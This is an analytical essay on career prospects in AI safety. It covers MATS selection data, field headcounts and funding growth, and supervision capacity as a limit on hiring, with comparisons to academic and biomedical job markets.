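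In three rounds before 2026, MATS used a commercial coding test called CodeSignal. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that a randomly chosen admitted applicant had a better score than a randomly chosen rejected one between 70% and 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among those admitted, however, test scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 in the three rounds). The overview recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

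Selection explains part of this. MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, and most of them did well on the test, so their scores varied less, which weakens the correlation. Anyone admitted with a poor score probably had another strength, such as an excellent research record, which lowers the correlation further. Test scores might predict performance quite well across all applicants but not among fellows. To find out, MATS would have to admit some people with low scores at random.

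The ratings are also a rough measure of performance. According to MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, the four ratings tend to rise and fall together, so mentors seem to be recording a general impression. That impression may depend on the project or on how well mentor and mentee got on, neither of which can be predicted from an application.

A work test that did not depend on mentors' impressions gave no more encouraging results. Eighty-seven applicants to the 2026 programme took the test, which Anthropic had designed, and their results had almost no correlation with MATS's own scores (0.05). The sample was small and had already been through selection, and in *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, MATS expects the correlation to be higher across all applicants.

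Mentors did not follow the scores very closely either. MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides the empirical finalists into ten groups by score. Mentors ranked 38% of the top group and 19% of the bottom one, but 30% of the third from bottom and under 2% of the fourth from bottom. Each group has only about 60 people, so some of this variation is chance. The table doesn't show the "strong floor" that the text describes, below which almost nobody gets ranked. Mentors also want different things. Those working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, gave weight to mathematics, while those working on ways to control AI systems cared more about software engineering and soft skills.

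To see what this much luck means, suppose applications account for a quarter of the variation in how well people would do, and two applicants' scores are one standard deviation apart, which is a large difference. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the lower-scoring applicant would do better about a third of the time. If applications account for half of the variation, which may be closer to the truth for the whole pool, this would still happen about a quarter of the time.

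A rejection by MATS is therefore weak evidence that somebody can't do AI safety research, especially if they were on the waiting list. A rejection at the first screen, which 90% of applicants passed, is stronger evidence. People who are narrowly rejected have good reason to try another programme, with different mentors and criteria, before drawing conclusions about their ability.

Medicine seems to have a similar problem. *A Critical Disconnect*, by Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues, compared the applications of emergency-medicine residents at five hospital programmes with their later performance. According to its subtitle, the selection factors "lack correlation" with how interns did.

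None of this shows whether hiring is a tournament or has a fixed bar, because luck can push somebody below a rival or below a set standard. In either case, the people hired aren't necessarily the best applicants.

### Places left empty

The better evidence for a hiring bar is that some programmes and employers leave places empty despite having hundreds of applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, reports that many fellowships accept under 3% of applicants and that many also admit fewer people than they have room for. At least a few of the 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships left places unfilled, possibly, according to the review, because too few applicants met the basic requirements.

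If that is right, those fellowships are not tournaments, even if their acceptance rates are low. But the claim rests on research that was then unpublished, and it doesn't distinguish a lack of good applicants from a lack of good matches. A programme may have unfilled places because its free mentors work in one subject and its strong applicants in another, or because people accept and then withdraw. MATS took 77 fellows in winter 2024–25, fewer than it had hoped, but it had also recruited fewer mentors than it wanted.

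For jobs, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that generalist openings often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organisation's expectations. A 2026 study drew on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety and 7 people who lead organisations or recruit in the field. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Several interviewees described posts that stayed open for months, and some candidates had heard employers say they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person.

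An employer with a hiring bar behaves this way, but other evidence from the same interviews fits less well. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready for the next stage. Some of them might not have been able to do the job, since another organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. Even so, the manager did not lack plausible candidates for the post.

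A post can also stay open for months because the employer is slow. One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. To an outsider, the post would have looked hard to fill despite a crowd of applicants, even if several of them were ready to do the job. A long vacancy is therefore weak evidence by itself that qualified applicants are scarce. One would also need to know how many searches ended with nobody hired, and whether the employer had found anyone acceptable along the way.

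Even where there is a bar, it may not measure the ability to do the work. Five of the interviewees on the hiring side described questions about values that really tested familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events or programmes a candidate had attended. Someone with 20 years in government could fail these and still be good at the job. In that case the employer has a bar, and its complaint about a shortage of suitable people is sincere, but the shortage is partly of its own making. (Some employers may also set the bar high because they have nobody to supervise a new recruit, which is a different problem.)

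Most of the career-changers in the interview study came forward after reading an earlier article by the same authors, so people with frustrating experiences may be overrepresented. The career-changers also had worked for 15 years on average, so what they encountered may not apply to a recent graduate seeking a junior research post.

Universities abandon searches too, so an occasional empty post in AI safety doesn't refute the comparison with academia. This argument would be stronger with figures, but the main counts of faculty hiring cover people in post, advertisements or departments' plans, and don't record how often a search ends without a hire. A cancelled search may also have nothing to do with the candidates, as at Brown.

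The evidence for a hiring bar in AI safety comes largely from what employers and rejected candidates remember, and the two groups have reasons to remember hiring differently. The field has no equivalent of the medical residency match, which records every unfilled position.

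## Fixed posts, growing budgets and the odds of a place

The first condition for a tournament is that the number of prizes is fixed beforehand. Universities come close to meeting it, since budgets and retirements largely determine how many professors they appoint. AI safety has been growing fast, but it has also been training more people. The odds of getting a job depend on both, so growth doesn't by itself rule out the comparison with academia.

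### How many successors a professor trains

If two of a professor's students earn PhDs every five years, a twenty-year career produces eight PhD holders. If the number of professorships stays the same, there is a post for only one of them. In *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, Ghaffarzadegan, Xue and Larson (2013) applied this count to whole disciplines and called it R0, after the epidemiological term for the number of people one infected person infects. They estimated it at 7.8 for American engineering, so about one engineering PhD in eight could become a professor if the number of posts never changed.

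R0 is the number of PhDs awarded in a year divided by the number of tenured and tenure-track professors, multiplied by the length of a career, usually taken as 20 years. An R0 of 7.8 means 0.39 new PhDs per professor per year. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* (Roy, Velasco and Edwards, 2024) repeated the calculation for 2006 to 2021 and got an average of 8.1. The implied chance of a faculty post fell from 18.5% in 2006 to 10.9% in 2014, then settled between 11.3% and 12%. For computer science departments inside engineering schools, it was about 12.6% in the last four years of the data.

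The figures for smaller disciplines are less reliable. Environmental engineering has the highest R0, at 17.3, but some universities report their environmental engineers under a joint category with civil engineering, where R0 is only 3.7. When Roy and colleagues combined these two categories with civil engineering, they got an R0 of 6.3.

R0 is also a better measure of how many people a field trains for each post it has than of the chances of someone who wants to be a professor. Discover, a science magazine, objected that the method treats every PhD graduate as a candidate, although many do not want to stay in academia. Roy and colleagues cite a survey by the journal *Nature* in which fewer than half of graduate students wanted a long-term academic career. If half of all engineering PhDs never apply, the odds for the others are closer to one in four.

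### What growth does to the odds

A post opens either because somebody leaves or because an employer adds one. Suppose people hold a post for L years on average, so that about 1/L of posts fall vacant each year, and the number of posts grows by a fraction g. For every existing post, p people finish their training each year. The absorption rate, the share of newly trained people for whom a post opens that year, is then:

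absorption rate = (g + 1/L) / p

With no growth, this is one divided by R0. The table uses the engineering figures, L = 20 and p = 0.39, for a field with 1,000 posts.

| Yearly growth in posts | Openings | People finishing training | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 390 | 13% |
| 1.3% | 63 | 390 | 16% |
| 5% | 100 | 390 | 26% |
| 25% | 300 | 390 | 77% |

Even modest growth makes a large difference because so few people leave. If the field grows 5% a year, growth creates as many openings as departures do, and at 34% there would be a post for everyone.

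The formula treats everyone as equally likely to leave in any given year. If people instead left after exactly 20 years, a field growing by 25% a year would have almost no departures, since hardly anybody would have been there that long. The last figure in the table would then be about 65% instead of 77%.

The 1.3% in the table is the actual growth of American science and engineering faculty between 1995 and 2010, according to *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering* (Ghaffarzadegan and Xu, 2018), a study of how hiring changed when professors began to stay longer. Until the end of 1993, most American universities could make professors retire at 70. After a federal law ended this, the share of faculty aged 60 or over rose from 12% in 1995 to 24% in 2010.

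To estimate the effect on hiring, Ghaffarzadegan and Xu built a simulation in which universities hire to replace leavers and to fill new posts, as in the formula. They ran it with the retirement rates of the late 1990s and again with the lower rates of later years. Later retirement reduced hiring by about 20%. Some states had abolished mandatory retirement several years before the federal law did, so they also compared universities that the federal law affected with universities where it changed nothing. This comparison supported the simulation.

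In the formula, the absorption rate shows a fall of that size, from 12.8% to 10.3%, when L rises from 20 years to 25 and the number of posts stays the same. Few AI safety jobs come with tenure, so people will probably leave them sooner. That makes more room for newcomers but also means their jobs are less secure.

### How fast AI safety has grown

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) provides the most detailed headcount. It counts full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on AI safety count as one.

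| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

Going from 400 to 1,100 in three years means growth of 40% a year. Some of that is better counting, because McAleese included more organisations the second time. But some is clearly real, since the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office did not exist in 2022 and account for 125 of the people in the 2025 lists.

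McAleese also fitted growth curves to the 2025 data and got 21% a year for technical posts and about 30% for non-technical ones. The average, weighted by the size of each group, is about 25%. These curves probably understate growth because they leave out any growth inside existing organisations. The data contain only one headcount per organisation and the year it started, so Google DeepMind appears with the same 30 safety researchers in 2010 as in 2025.

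The headcount is rough. McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and guessed how many people worked on AI safety. Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, replied that it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. They also expected the total to be too low because it left out several Chinese groups and many academics who work on AI safety outside AI safety organisations. The figures of 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI also look low for companies of their size. But a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought perhaps only a quarter of its 25 listed people belonged in the count.

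Not all of the 1,100 are jobs that someone leaving a fellowship could apply for. About 130 of the technical researchers are in university groups, where presumably many of the places are for doctoral students.

### Do more good applicants lead to more posts?

Philanthropic budgets have grown much faster than headcount. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The funder expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026, about as much as in all of 2025.

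Many of these grants cover several years, so less than $1 billion will be spent in any one year. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years, and Redwood Research more than $70 million over two. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving also encourages organisations to spend more on computing power and to raise salaries, neither of which adds posts. An organisation with plenty of money may still lack people to supervise new staff.

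Even so, a few grants could noticeably change the size of the field. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. McAleese counted 25 people there in 2025, so if capacity means staff, Epoch alone would add about 50 people.

Other funders are also expanding, though it is often unclear how much of their money will go to AI safety. Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million to the field in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, expects to spend at least $1 billion over a year, according to Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. That money also covers medical research, jobs and community programmes, and the safety of AI models is only one part of one programme.

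AI safety fails the first condition if more good applicants lead to more posts. Growth alone doesn't show that they do. If a funder decided every January how many posts to pay for, regardless of who applied, the field could grow every year and still be a tournament.

Coefficient Giving says in a post that it intends to keep expanding for as long as it finds work worth funding, and that it believes there are more promising projects than people to carry them out. A funder that wants more applicants has a reason to say this, and the post ends by encouraging readers to apply for jobs at the organisations it funds. Its actions are better evidence that it will create places for strong candidates. Twelve days after first speaking to Jacob Tsimerman, a prize-winning mathematician, it approved $10 million for him to start an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.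 It also has a scheme, Project Tailwind, for finding and paying people who want to found new organisations. A history department, by contrast, usually can't create a professorship for an outstanding candidate.

Not every capable person gets a post created for them. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many good proposals and says its main constraint is its own staff's time. A Fields medallist can get a hearing within days, but someone who has just finished a first fellowship can't expect that.

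The answer also depends on the period. Within one application round, the number of MATS fellowships is fixed at about 120, however good the applicants are. Over a year or two the number can grow, and MATS has moved to three rounds a year to train more people. Most employers can probably also add jobs within a year or two if a funder agrees, a short time compared with the decade a future professor has to commit. On the evidence so far, a single fellowship round meets the first condition, but AI safety jobs over a year or two do not.

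### How many openings for how many fellows?

A field can add posts and still offer poor odds. Nobody seems to publish the number of AI safety jobs that open each year, but the formula gives a rough idea. The field had 1,100 posts in 2025. With growth of 25%, and if 10% of people leave each year, it needs 275 people for new posts and 110 to replace those who leave, or 385 in total. The 10% is a guess, because nobody appears to have measured it.

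*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. There would then be posts for 15% to 19% of them, only slightly better than the 13% for engineering PhDs in a faculty that isn't growing. The margin is small because AI safety produces about two fellows a year for every existing post, while American engineering produces 0.39 PhDs a year for every professor.

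The estimate is sensitive to several things that nobody knows well:

| Assumption | Openings in a year | Share of 2,000 fellows | Share of 2,500 fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 posts, 25% growth, 10% leaving | 385 | 19% | 15% |
| Growth of 40%, as between the two headcounts | 550 | 28% | 22% |
| Twice as many posts to begin with | 770 | 39% | 31% |
| The field doubles in a year | 1,210 | 61% | 48% |
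| No growth | 110 | 6% | 4% |
| Technical posts only, growing by 21% | 186 | 9% | 7% |

A newer headcount would probably raise the estimate, because the 2025 figure is likely too low and predates most of the large grants of 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists a reliable count for 2026 among the things the field most needs and doesn't have.

The last row of the table points the other way. The 2,000 to 2,500 fellows are all in technical research, but nearly half of the 1,100 posts are not. Some technical fellows take policy jobs, and some technical posts go to people who have never done a fellowship, so fellows and posts can't be matched exactly. Governance looks less crowded by the same arithmetic. It has about 200 openings, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the number of fellows in the mid-hundreds.

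Some fellows are also counted twice. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, looked at the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had done at least one of nine fellowships, and found that 21.5% had done another fellowship and 11.1% had done one afterwards. If 11% of the people finishing in 2026 go on to another fellowship instead of looking for a job, the first estimate rises to between 17% and 22%. Others will return to a PhD or to their previous employer and won't be looking either.

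A more serious objection is that former fellows seem to have done much better than this. Clay estimated that about 80% of those in his data were still working in AI safety, and MATS reports the same figure for people who took part before 2025.

Clay warns that his 80% figure is rough. He judged by eye who was working in AI safety, without a formal definition, and people who left the field may be less likely to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn. But much of the gap is probably because fellowships used to be much smaller. If 80% of 2,000 fellows found posts in the field, the field would have to hire 1,600 people in a year, more than its entire 2025 headcount. If each of its three yearly rounds has 120 fellows, MATS alone will train 360 people a year, almost as many as the estimated number of openings.

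Past fellows' record is therefore a poor guide for somebody starting now, unless the field more than doubles in a year. The true figure for 2026 is probably above 19%, because the headcount is out of date and some fellows aren't looking for jobs, but well below 80%.

### When the growth stopped in biomedicine

Most of the openings in this estimate exist only because the field is growing. American biomedical research was once in a similar position. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, from about $14 billion to about $27 billion. It then kept the budget roughly flat for years, while inflation reduced what the money could buy.

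Much of the extra money went to laboratories as research grants, which pay for students and postdocs but rarely for permanent posts. *Decoupling of the minority PhD talent pool and assistant professor hiring* notes that the number of biomedical PhDs grew after the budget doubled.

Openings depend on how fast a field's budget is growing, so they can fall sharply when growth stops, even if the budget isn't cut. The field of 1,000 posts described earlier, growing by 5% a year, has 100 openings for 390 newly trained people. If growth stops, it has 50 openings the next year, half as many. If the field had been growing by 25% a year, openings would fall from 300 to 50. The faster a field has been growing, the more openings its newcomers lose when growth stops.

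People who started training during the boom keep entering the job market. At the pace Freeman and colleagues found in the 1990s, somebody who entered graduate school in 2002, when money was plentiful, would have been ready to apply for faculty posts in about 2014. Those who don't get a post often try again. *Market share and recent hiring trends in anthropology faculty positions* gives the example of a discipline with 500 new PhDs and 100 jobs a year. If nobody gives up, as many as 2,000 people are competing for 100 jobs after five years.

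Biomedicine does seem to have built up such a backlog. *Navigating the path to a biomedical science career* cites a 2006 survey in which about 17% of people who had finished their PhDs five or six years earlier, in the middle of the doubling, were still postdocs. *A Note on PhD Population Growth in Biomedical Sciences* (Ghaffarzadegan, Hawley and colleagues, 2015) reports that by 2015 there was about one tenure-track post for every 6.3 biomedical PhDs, and that R0 had risen over time.

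The doubling is unlikely to be the only cause. Professors were retiring later, and the recession of 2007–2009 hurt university budgets. The problem was also already visible in 1998, the year the doubling began, when a Research Council report recommended "restraint" in the growth of life-science graduate student numbers, according to *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows*. The extra money let laboratories take on more students instead.

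### Could AI safety repeat it?

The most worrying similarity is that the same source of money pays for trainees and for posts. Coefficient Giving's budget includes field-building, which covers many fellowships, so a larger budget increases the number of job seekers as well as the number of jobs. If the field stopped growing, estimated openings would fall from 385 to 110 a year. If it shrank by 10% a year, employers wouldn't need to replace anybody who left, and there would be no openings. A university with tenured staff would find it hard to shrink that quickly.

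But the backlog would probably be much smaller than in biomedicine. A fellowship lasts about three months, so everyone in training when the money stopped would soon finish, and programmes could cancel the next round. Someone six years into graduate school when the NIH budget stalled had much more to lose by changing course than a fellow would. In AI safety, the people hit hardest might be those already in jobs, who could have to compete with new fellows.

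The field has lost a major funder before. The Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began making large grants in early 2022, including for AI safety. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would be unable to honour many of its promised grants. People who had left other work relying on that money then had to seek support from the remaining funders, who had more applicants than before.

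The field kept growing after FTX collapsed. McAleese's headcount from after the collapse is far higher than the one from before it, even allowing for better counting. But FTX was a new funder, and Coefficient Giving was still there. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that Coefficient Giving supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. Most of that comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. If they stopped funding AI safety, no other current funder could take over most of the grants.

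AI companies and governments pay for their own staff, so not all of the field depends on one couple's money. This is some reassurance for a junior researcher, but nonprofits employ many people in the field. Clay's preliminary results suggest that most former fellows who stay in AI safety work for nonprofits.

New donors could make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving. In November 2026, Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values that 80% at $112 billion. One per cent of that would equal what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Many employees may donate too, though most can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

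This money has not arrived yet and is not guaranteed. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The pledge's value can also change quickly, as it did from the nearly $80 billion in that title to $112 billion a month later. It is also unclear what the donors will support, and charities working on global health and animal welfare hope for a share.

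Anthropic is separately committing 5% of its shares to the Public Benefit Fund. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives the effect of AI on workers as an example of what the fund might pay for, and describes AI safety research as in-house work. Some of the new money may therefore create safety jobs at Anthropic, or no safety jobs at all, rather than posts at independent organisations.

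Coefficient Giving is making larger grants in 2026 partly to give organisations time to hire and expand before any new donors appear. If those donors do appear, the field could keep growing for years, and the fellows now in training would have much better odds than 15–19%. If they don't, the field will have expanded because it counted on money that never came, as some people did in 2022.

The new sources of money (the founders' pledge, the employees' donations and the OpenAI Foundation's budget) all depend largely on the value of AI companies. A sharp fall in that value could reduce both gifts to nonprofits and hiring for the companies' own safety teams in the same year.

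## Supervision and management as the limit on hiring

An employer can have money for a post and hundreds of applicants and still hire nobody, because a new junior researcher takes up a senior researcher's time. Suppose a newcomer needs eight hours of that time a week and at first produces only what the senior researcher could have done in five. Even if somebody else paid the salary, the team would lose three hours a week. If another applicant needed one hour a week and produced what would take the senior researcher 15, the team would gain 14. An employer with few senior staff will wait for someone like the second applicant, and the post may stay empty for months.

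The first applicant might still be a good investment, since after a year they may need little help and produce a lot. But the employer bears the loss first, and a senior employee can direct only a few such people at once. If money is plentiful, the limit on junior hiring is supervision capacity, the number of junior people that senior staff can direct without quality falling.

### What employers told MATS

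The main evidence that supervision and management limit hiring in AI safety comes from MATS, which interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote the report. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most of the interviews concerned technical work. MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't say how many interviewees held each view.

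Technical organisations told MATS that they lacked senior people who could supervise others, even when they had funding. They therefore looked for people who could choose their own research questions and contribute almost immediately. A bad hire would waste supervision they couldn't spare, so they relied much more on having worked with a candidate, or on a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, than on credentials, interviews or even publications.

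Some larger organisations had the opposite problem. They clearly had the capacity to take more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring. Their position is much closer to that of a history department waiting for the dean's permission, and they would presumably fill an extra post at once. MATS doesn't say how many organisations were in this position.

MATS has an interest in the answer. The report presents fellowships as a way for employers to observe people before hiring them, and ends by inviting donations to MATS. But an organisation that trains junior researchers gains nothing obvious by reporting that employers can't absorb them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches the same conclusion and mentions supporting research by BlueDot Impact, but its author warns that much of the review relies on publications by MATS and Kidd.

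An older comment on MATS's *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024) quotes an employer, Anthropic's interpretability team, which expected its growth to be "bottlenecked on management capacity" and was finding it hard to hire a manager.

Kidd gave more detail in January 2026 in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. MATS sponsors the podcast, and its host has donated to MATS. Kidd said employers tell him that they have the money to hire, but that few applicants are good enough to justify the extra management. He said managers at OpenAI have 10 to 20 direct reports, and that one manager at Anthropic has 18. Even a manager who did nothing else could give each of 18 people only about two hours a week, so a team can grow that large only if its members need little direction.

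### How fast senior staff can multiply

A field can train its own supervisors, but slowly. Suppose each senior trains m juniors for T years, and a share f of those juniors become seniors who stay in the field. Every T years, the number of seniors is multiplied by 1 + fm, so:

yearly growth = (1 + fm)^(1/T) − 1

If a field has 100 seniors who each supervise three juniors for four years, and one junior in three becomes a senior, the field will have 200 seniors after four years. It can then take 600 juniors instead of 300, a growth rate of about 19% a year.

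| Juniors per senior (m) | Share who become seniors (f) | Years of training (T) | Yearly growth in seniors | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 4 | 19% | 4 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2 | 41% | 2 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 4 | 32% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 4 | 11% | 6.8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 4 | 7% | 9.6 |

These values are illustrative, and there seem to be no measurements of any of them for AI safety. The model leaves out departures. If 10% of the original seniors leave each year and everyone in training still finishes, the 19% in the first row falls to about 13%.

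Budgets can grow much faster than the number of seniors. Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments to AI safety will have risen about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. The number of seniors would take just over ten years to grow that much at 19% a year, and more than five years at 41%. Not all of that money pays for posts, but the gap is wide enough that supervision could replace money as the main limit on hiring within a year or two.

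The field has grown somewhat faster than 19% a year. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd puts yearly growth in the number of researchers at 25%, and McAleese's growth curves imply the same rate. Growth may be faster because people are ready to supervise after less than four years, or because experienced researchers are arriving from universities and other companies. In the model, an experienced recruit, who needs no training first, opens three junior places immediately.

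Some teams have grown even faster. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that FAR.AI, a nonprofit, was doubling. One way to grow this fast is to hire senior staff from other AI safety organisations, but this doesn't increase the field's total supervision capacity.

Employers also have less reason to train people who then leave. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains the economist Gary Becker's old argument that firms won't pay to teach general skills if a rival can then hire the trained worker. Suppose half of a nonprofit's new seniors leave for an AI company. In the first row of the table, the field's supply of seniors still grows by 19% a year, but the nonprofit's grows by only 11%. Law firms recover the cost of training before associates leave by billing clients for their first-year work, but research nonprofits usually have no clients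 to bill.

### Why professors take more trainees

Universities make training worthwhile in a different way. *The writing on the wall* (2013) describes biomedical laboratories that pay PhD students from research grants rather than training grants. A research grant commits the professor to producing results, and the students do much of the work. The professor needs those results to win the next grant, and so benefits from taking on an extra student.

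*A fair deal for PhD students and postdocs* (2013) concludes that universities and professors recruit students mainly as cheap labour, though it acknowledges that many academics vigorously reject this and say they are committed to training. Both could be true, because a professor can care about students and still benefit from having more of them. In *Jonathan Yewdell Discusses Viral Immunology, Vaccine Development, Navigating a Scientific Career* (2024), the immunologist calls the situation a conflict of interest. He thinks science confused its trainees with its workforce and should have hired professionals instead.

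The incentive may also reinforce itself. In *Safety in numbers?*, Jacobs (2024) recounts a colleague's complaint that large laboratories look more productive and so attract more money, even if they produce little per person. Jacobs thought the colleague had exaggerated the number of students, and he notes that funding reviewers almost always consider the quality of supervision, but he agrees that some professors take on too many students. In *Shaping the Future of Research* (2015), junior scientists complained that nobody checked the number of trainees against the number of jobs. For example, according to *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (2013), the doubling of the NIH budget drew in many postdocs with foreign PhDs without a matching rise in permanent faculty posts.

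Professors also have limited time, but when they take on too many students, much of the harm falls on the students, who get worse training and face more competition for jobs. An AI safety employer that hires too many juniors bears more of the harm itself, because it pays them staff salaries and its senior people fall behind on their own work. So academia tends to admit people and turn them down for faculty jobs years later, while AI safety employers turn them away at the start.

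### Do fellowships bring back the professor's incentive?

A fellowship puts a mentor in a position more like a professor's. Donors pay for the programme, and the mentor gets about three months of research help from someone who has passed a demanding selection process. In return, the mentor supervises the fellow, and MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor. If the project goes well, it advances the mentor's research and gives the fellow a paper and a reference. Neither the mentor nor the programme needs to have a job to offer afterwards.

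But an individual mentor has little chance to take on many trainees. MATS decides how many people to admit, and in summer 2026 it had 120 fellows for 100 mentors. Many mentors also work for organisations that are hiring, so they have a reason to use the fellowship to find good colleagues.

Employers told MATS that three months was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who did well only under close supervision. Other employers wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

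Programmes and their funders are probably more tempted than mentors to train too many people. A programme with enough money and mentors can double its intake without creating any jobs. According to Kidd, applications from mentors are growing by 50% a year and those from would-be fellows even faster, while the number of working researchers is growing by 25%. MATS has some reason to limit its intake because it publishes the share of former fellows who stay in the field, and that share would fall if too few found jobs.

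### Are mentors really scarce?

The field does not seem to lack people willing to supervise. MATS accepted everyone who applied to be a mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% of applicants for winter 2026, as Kidd reports in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. At that rate, a programme with 100 mentors would turn away about 270 others. If only half of those could each direct one fellow well, there would be room for another 135 fellows, more than a whole summer round of MATS.

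MATS may reject most mentor applicants because good mentors are scarce. But it also tries to cover a range of research topics, so it may turn down a good supervisor because it already has enough mentors in that person's subject. People in the field also disagree about which mentors are good. One commenter on Kidd's article complained that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems in technical alignment, in favour of others with easier but useless projects.

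The number of mentors may also depend on money and staff. A programme that could pay for only 120 fellows would have little use for 370 mentors. In that case, extra funding would create more fellowships, and supervision wouldn't be the main limit on training.

Mentoring is also a much smaller commitment than managing. Someone may gladly spend an hour a week with a fellow they don't have to pay, but not want to manage an employee for years. The 27% is therefore only weak evidence against a shortage of managers, though it is stronger evidence that some people will supervise newcomers. A lack of supervision thus seems more likely to limit jobs than fellowships.

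### Research managers

One remedy is to divide the supervisor's job between two people. *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months*, by someone who coached MATS participants, describes an arrangement in which the mentor by default meets each participant for 30 minutes a week and discusses only the research. The research manager, or coach, handles almost everything else, including holding participants to their goals, settling conflicts, and helping with career planning and even sleep.

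One research manager can support many people. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* (2026) gives the example of a fellowship where one manager looks after five groups, each with a mentor and three or four junior researchers. If research managers let every senior researcher direct six juniors instead of three, growth in the model rises from 19% to 32%.

However, research managers save mentors time without necessarily replacing the mentors' judgement. Employers told MATS that perhaps the most important skill, and the hardest to teach, was research taste, the ability to pick a promising question and set priorities without constant guidance. If six juniors learn less of this than three would have, a smaller share of them will become seniors. If that share drops from a third to a sixth, the whole gain disappears and growth returns to 19%.

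*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that good research managers are also hard to find. Kidd says employers want excellent people managers who also have research experience, and few people have both qualifications. The review gives more reason for optimism about where to look, because a great research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher.

The job has drawbacks for someone who wants a research career. A manager makes no progress on their own research agenda and may lose momentum on existing projects, and managing people can be emotionally tiring. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* mentions these drawbacks but still recommends the job, at least for people who already have a good publication. Its author was considering a permanent move into research management and did not set out to make a balanced comparison.

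### New organisations and large grants

Another proposal is to let people lead sooner. In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn, who had just founded Apollo Research, argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that existing employers were growing too slowly to use the people they rejected. He guessed there were 2 to 20 capable people for every place. The lower figure counted only people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one included those who would need up to half a year with decent mentorship.

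Hobbhahn agreed that mentors were scarce but replied that every senior person had once been junior. He said that some fairly junior people already had management experience or good research ideas, and that many able mentors worked at large AI companies that gave them little reason to take on newcomers. He wanted funders to offer groups of up to five people between $100,000 and $300,000 each for about a year of research. In the model, this would shorten T. If people can lead after two years instead of four, growth rises from 19% to 41%, provided they train others as well as a more experienced person would.

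The senior programme officer for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, replied in the comments that the funder set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person to do something else, because new organisations often brought complications, particularly when their founders were young and inexperienced. The officer was also the only person there who worked mainly on technical research grants, so even good proposals might have had to wait.

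Coefficient Giving is much keener on new organisations in 2026, particularly those founded by people who now work at leading AI companies, the sort of mentors Hobbhahn thought were going to waste. But a new institute with a very large budget, such as Resolution, also needs experienced staff, and if it hires them from other safety organisations, it takes supervisors away from the junior staff there. Jacob Tsimerman's institute could add more to the total number of supervisors by attracting established mathematicians from outside the field, although they might need time to learn enough about AI safety to supervise others.

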